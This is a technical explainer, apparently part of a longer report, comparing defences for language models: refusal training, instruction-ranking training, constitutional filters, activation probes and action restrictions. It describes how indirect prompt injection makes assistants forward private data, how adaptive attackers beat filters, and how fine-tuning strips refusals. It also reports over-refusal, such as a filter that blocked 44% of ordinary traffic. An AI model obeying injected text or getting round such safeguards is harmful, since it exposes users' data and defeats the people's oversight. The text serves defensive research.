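| Attackers who know of the defence | Cannot exceed the proven limit, which is useful only for small budgets | A better attack may find leaks that the audit missed | 89.2% accuracy on location data, using only labels |
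| Access the defender needs | Training data and control of training | Training data and the ability to train | The model's scores, its training records and similar records from outside |

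## Case: safety training and separate filters for language models

The earlier cases mostly concern classifiers, where attackers want a wrong label, a copy of the model or facts about its training data. Someone who attacks a chatbot may instead want correct instructions for making a chemical weapon, which the model could write but its developer forbids. ETSI drew up its table before chatbots came into wide use, and the 2024 edition still covers the same five attacks and has no clause on language models. But the distinction depends only on whether a defence changes the protected model, so it applies to chatbots too.

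A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or leave the model unchanged and use separate filters to screen prompts and answers. In Anthropic's tests, filters stopped far more attacks than refusal training did, but attackers have bypassed simpler filters by adapting to them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on a model's output. In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions to override those of someone with more authority, as when a user tries to make a company's chatbot ignore the company's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An assistant summarising an email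 may therefore treat a sentence in it as a command and forward the user's other messages to a stranger.

Both are inference-stage attacks, because ETSI's definition covers everything that attackers launch at the deployment stage. The closest row in the table is evasion, where the attacker also crafts an input and does not change the parameters. But ETSI defines adversarial examples as inputs that lead to an incorrect prediction, and a jailbroken model's answer can be dangerous because it is correct, so a new row would fit better. Poisoning the training text so that a phrase works as a jailbreak is still a backdoor attack.

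Safety training updates the model's parameters, so it is a model-enhancement defence. A filter is model-agnostic because it leaves the model it protects unchanged, even if the filter is itself a trained large language model. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every conversation, is also model-agnostic, although it can change the model's answers considerably.

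### Rewarding refusals

In a common form of refusal training, the model writes several answers to a request, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers score high if they decline a harmful request or help with a harmless one. If the scores favour refusals too strongly, the model learns to refuse harmless requests as well.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared a model with refusal training to one trained only to be helpful. On a sample of prompts from paid testers, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model with refusal training and 16% against the helpful-only model. The difference was small partly because the testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past filters. In another test, which used only jailbreaks that had worked on a helpful-only model, 86% still worked on a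 model with refusal training.

A developer can also add attacks to the training prompts and reward the model for resisting them, as in adversarial training for images. An attacker can write any text, with no equivalent of the limit on how much each pixel can change. The training therefore covers only the kinds of attack that the developer thought of or a search found. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this type (Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injection) and found that none was robust to adaptive attacks.

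### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI also trains models to rank where their instructions come from. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer of an application, the user, and finally the output of tools such as a web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let B be the set of acceptable answers, which at first contains every possible answer. For each source in order of rank, let C be the set of answers that its instructions allow. Then

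new B = B ∩ C if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose a developer requires answers of under 50 words and a user asks for French. The model can follow both instructions, so it should write a short answer in French. If a web page then contains an instruction to write 500 words, the model should ignore that instruction because it conflicts with the developer's limit.

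Taken literally, the rule does not cover every injection. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to email the summary to a stranger, the two instructions do not conflict, so the model could follow both. The rule prevents this only if a higher-ranked instruction forbids actions that the user did not request.

The training works as follows:

1. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN", and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it.
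2. An attacker model without safety training writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model disobey. It tries the message on the current model and revises it, within a fixed number of attempts.
3. The model in training answers the final message several times.
4. The program scores the answers, and training makes the passing ones more likely.

A program does the scoring, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful. But a model could pass many of these tasks by refusing everything, since a refusal never reveals a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless tasks where a refusal counts as a failure, such as one with a password that is not confidential.

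They trained GPT-5-Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% afterwards, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52.

The training caused few additional wrong refusals. On harmless tasks like those in the training, the failure rate fell from 21% to 0%. On TensorTrust, a separate test, it rose from 9% to 10%. When Guo and colleagues left the harmless tasks out of the training, the average failure rate on the two tests was 16.9% instead of 5.0%, while average robustness was only 1.6 points higher. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

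Models differ widely in how well they follow such a ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models obeyed the user when a tool's output conflicted with the user's instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time. Depending on the level of constraint, GPT 5.4 did so 93.7% to 99.5% of the time and GLM 5 did so 61.4% to 83.4% of the time. Adding protective instructions to the prompt helped on average, but an operator has to test whether they help a particular model.

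### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues built two filters for Claude, one to read prompts and one to read answers. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to acquire restricted chemicals.

A helpful-only model wrote questions on all these subjects, along with harmless and harmful answers. To make the examples more varied, Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. They then fine-tuned language models on this data. The answer filter updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

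About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and could earn up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. But this version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to use as a product.

The next version of the filters was practical. It cut the success rate of the jailbreaks in the second test from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 ordinary conversations tested, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was larger for users with chemistry questions. Filters for a wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

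The software around a filter can fail too. During the first test, the filter worked correctly, but a programming error let testers read up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it.

### The 2026 version

A filter that checks only the prompt or only the answer can miss harm that is clear from the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer in the context of the prompt. This filter was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce compute, they had a lighter filter check every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a heavier filter.

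The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the two-filter design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
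| One filter for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation monitor, then expensive filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final design uses less computing. If the two-filter design added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final design would add less than 1%.

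The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the two-filter design's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the two-filter design refused 0.073%, so most of the difference must have causes other than the change in design, such as different settings or traffic.

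No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's activations

The monitor in the final design uses the model's activations instead of text. These are internal values that the model already calculates for each token. The simplest monitor, a linear probe, multiplies these values by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a probability of harm. For a 27-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token.

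Training a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by e^z, where z is the probe's current score for harm, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With two tokens that score −2 and 3, the first gets less than 1% of the weight and the second more than 99%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.

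A probe is model-agnostic by ETSI's test because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But it requires access to the model's internals while the model runs, which a customer who can only send queries does not have. A probe is also fitted to a particular model, so a developer who retrains the model may need to retrain the probe.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a larger probe with about 350,000 parameters and a memory of earlier tokens. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages to detect when someone was using Beam, Reflection AI's language model, for cyberattacks. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the text, and set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On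 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 only 0.03%, although Kimi K3 classified whole sessions while the probe monitored each token.

The probe reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on a fifth graphics processor, separate from the four that ran the model. When the probe shared those four, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

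Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Counting attacks flagged by the probe as failures lowered the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this does not show how the probe would perform against someone trying to avoid it. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes trained on short texts do not work reliably on long ones.

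### Altering the prompt

SmoothLLM applies the voting idea behind randomised smoothing to text by combining the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt. The model does not change, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that every prompt requires several runs and that the answers may get worse. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters may fail after the alterations, but a jailbreak in ordinary prose probably has a better chance because its meaning can survive a few changed letters.

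Operators can use fewer resources by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both methods on an assistant with access to tools. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%.

Adaptive attackers also get past filters that look for injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini. An automated attacker that could revise its text based on which attempts worked succeeded 28% of the time, although it had no information about which defence the assistant used.

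### Limiting what a deceived model can do

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats injection as an authorisation problem. Designers can assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do, instead of trying to recognise every malicious sentence. For example, an ordinary program might allow payments only to accounts that the user has already approved. After a successful injection, the model could still output a request to pay the attacker, but the program would reject it.

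Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions. For example, one model could read incoming invoices and return only an amount and a date. A second model, with access to the bank account, would never see the invoices and so could not follow instructions hidden in them.

Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent held up against Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker. Progent restricts which tools an assistant may use and how. This result is encouraging, but the attacker had a small budget and no access to the model's internals. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argues that confidence in such designs is premature because their designers have mostly tested them on fixed sets of attacks.

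These restrictions also depend on knowing what the user wants. If the user says "pay Anna £50", a program can check the payment against the request, but if the user says "do whatever this email asks", almost any action could be legitimate. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on such open-ended requests.

Restricting a model's actions does little against a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful. A chatbot with no tools can still write dangerous instructions, so the developer has to stop the model from writing them or block them before they reach the user.

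### Layers that fail together

Using several defences can help because an attacker has to beat all of them with the same input. If a model resists 90% of attacks and a filter catches 90%, only 1% succeed, provided the filter catches the attacks that get past the model as often as it catches others. If the same attacks get past both, 10% succeed. Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters "may have correlated failures" with the models they monitor.

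Guo and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Adding a monitor that read the trained model's answers cut the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, so it stopped only about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The monitor was a second copy of the same model, so it may well have shared some of the model's weaknesses.

Extra layers of defence are not always worth adding. Guo and colleagues found that, against fixed attacks, several simple additions made the original model more robust but did little for the trained model, and some made it worse. The monitor was more useful against an attacker model that kept learning, because it slowed the rise in the attacker's success rate.

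Different kinds of filter seem to work better together than similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text filter agreed less about which conversations were suspicious than two text filters did. Combining the probe with a text filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two text filters, and used less computation. They tested the combinations on recorded attacks, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last against someone trying to fool both filters.

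### Costs and access

A provider that runs its own model can train it, filter its text and monitor its activations. A company that rents the model through an interface can only add text filters and restrict the model's actions. Restricting actions should come first for an assistant with access to money or private data. Filters do not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. Safety training is part of the downloaded model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can remove refusals by fine-tuning.

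| | Training to rank instructions | Constitutional Classifiers | Activation probe for cyber misuse | Restrictions on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Not listed; changes the model | Not listed; leaves the model unchanged | Not listed; leaves the model unchanged | Not listed; leaves the model unchanged |
| Cost in accuracy | Few extra wrong refusals; slightly worse chat answers | 0.38 points more refusals in 2025; 0.05% of traffic refused in 2026 | False alarms on 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | None in the model; may block legitimate actions, especially in open-ended tasks |
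| Overhead | Extra training with a live attacker; none per query | 23.7% more computing in 2025, probably under 1% in 2026 | Output 4.8% slower on shared processors, or 0.6% with an extra one | Writing the rules and checking each action |
| Attackers who know of the defence | Human attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks | One high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of testing | Not tested; recorded attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time | Progent held up against a low-budget adaptive attacker that did not know which defence it faced |
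| Access the defender needs | Weights and the ability to train | Prompts, answers and a model to fine-tune as a filter; the 2026 version also needs activations | Activations while the model runs, and labelled examples | Control of the tools and software around the model |
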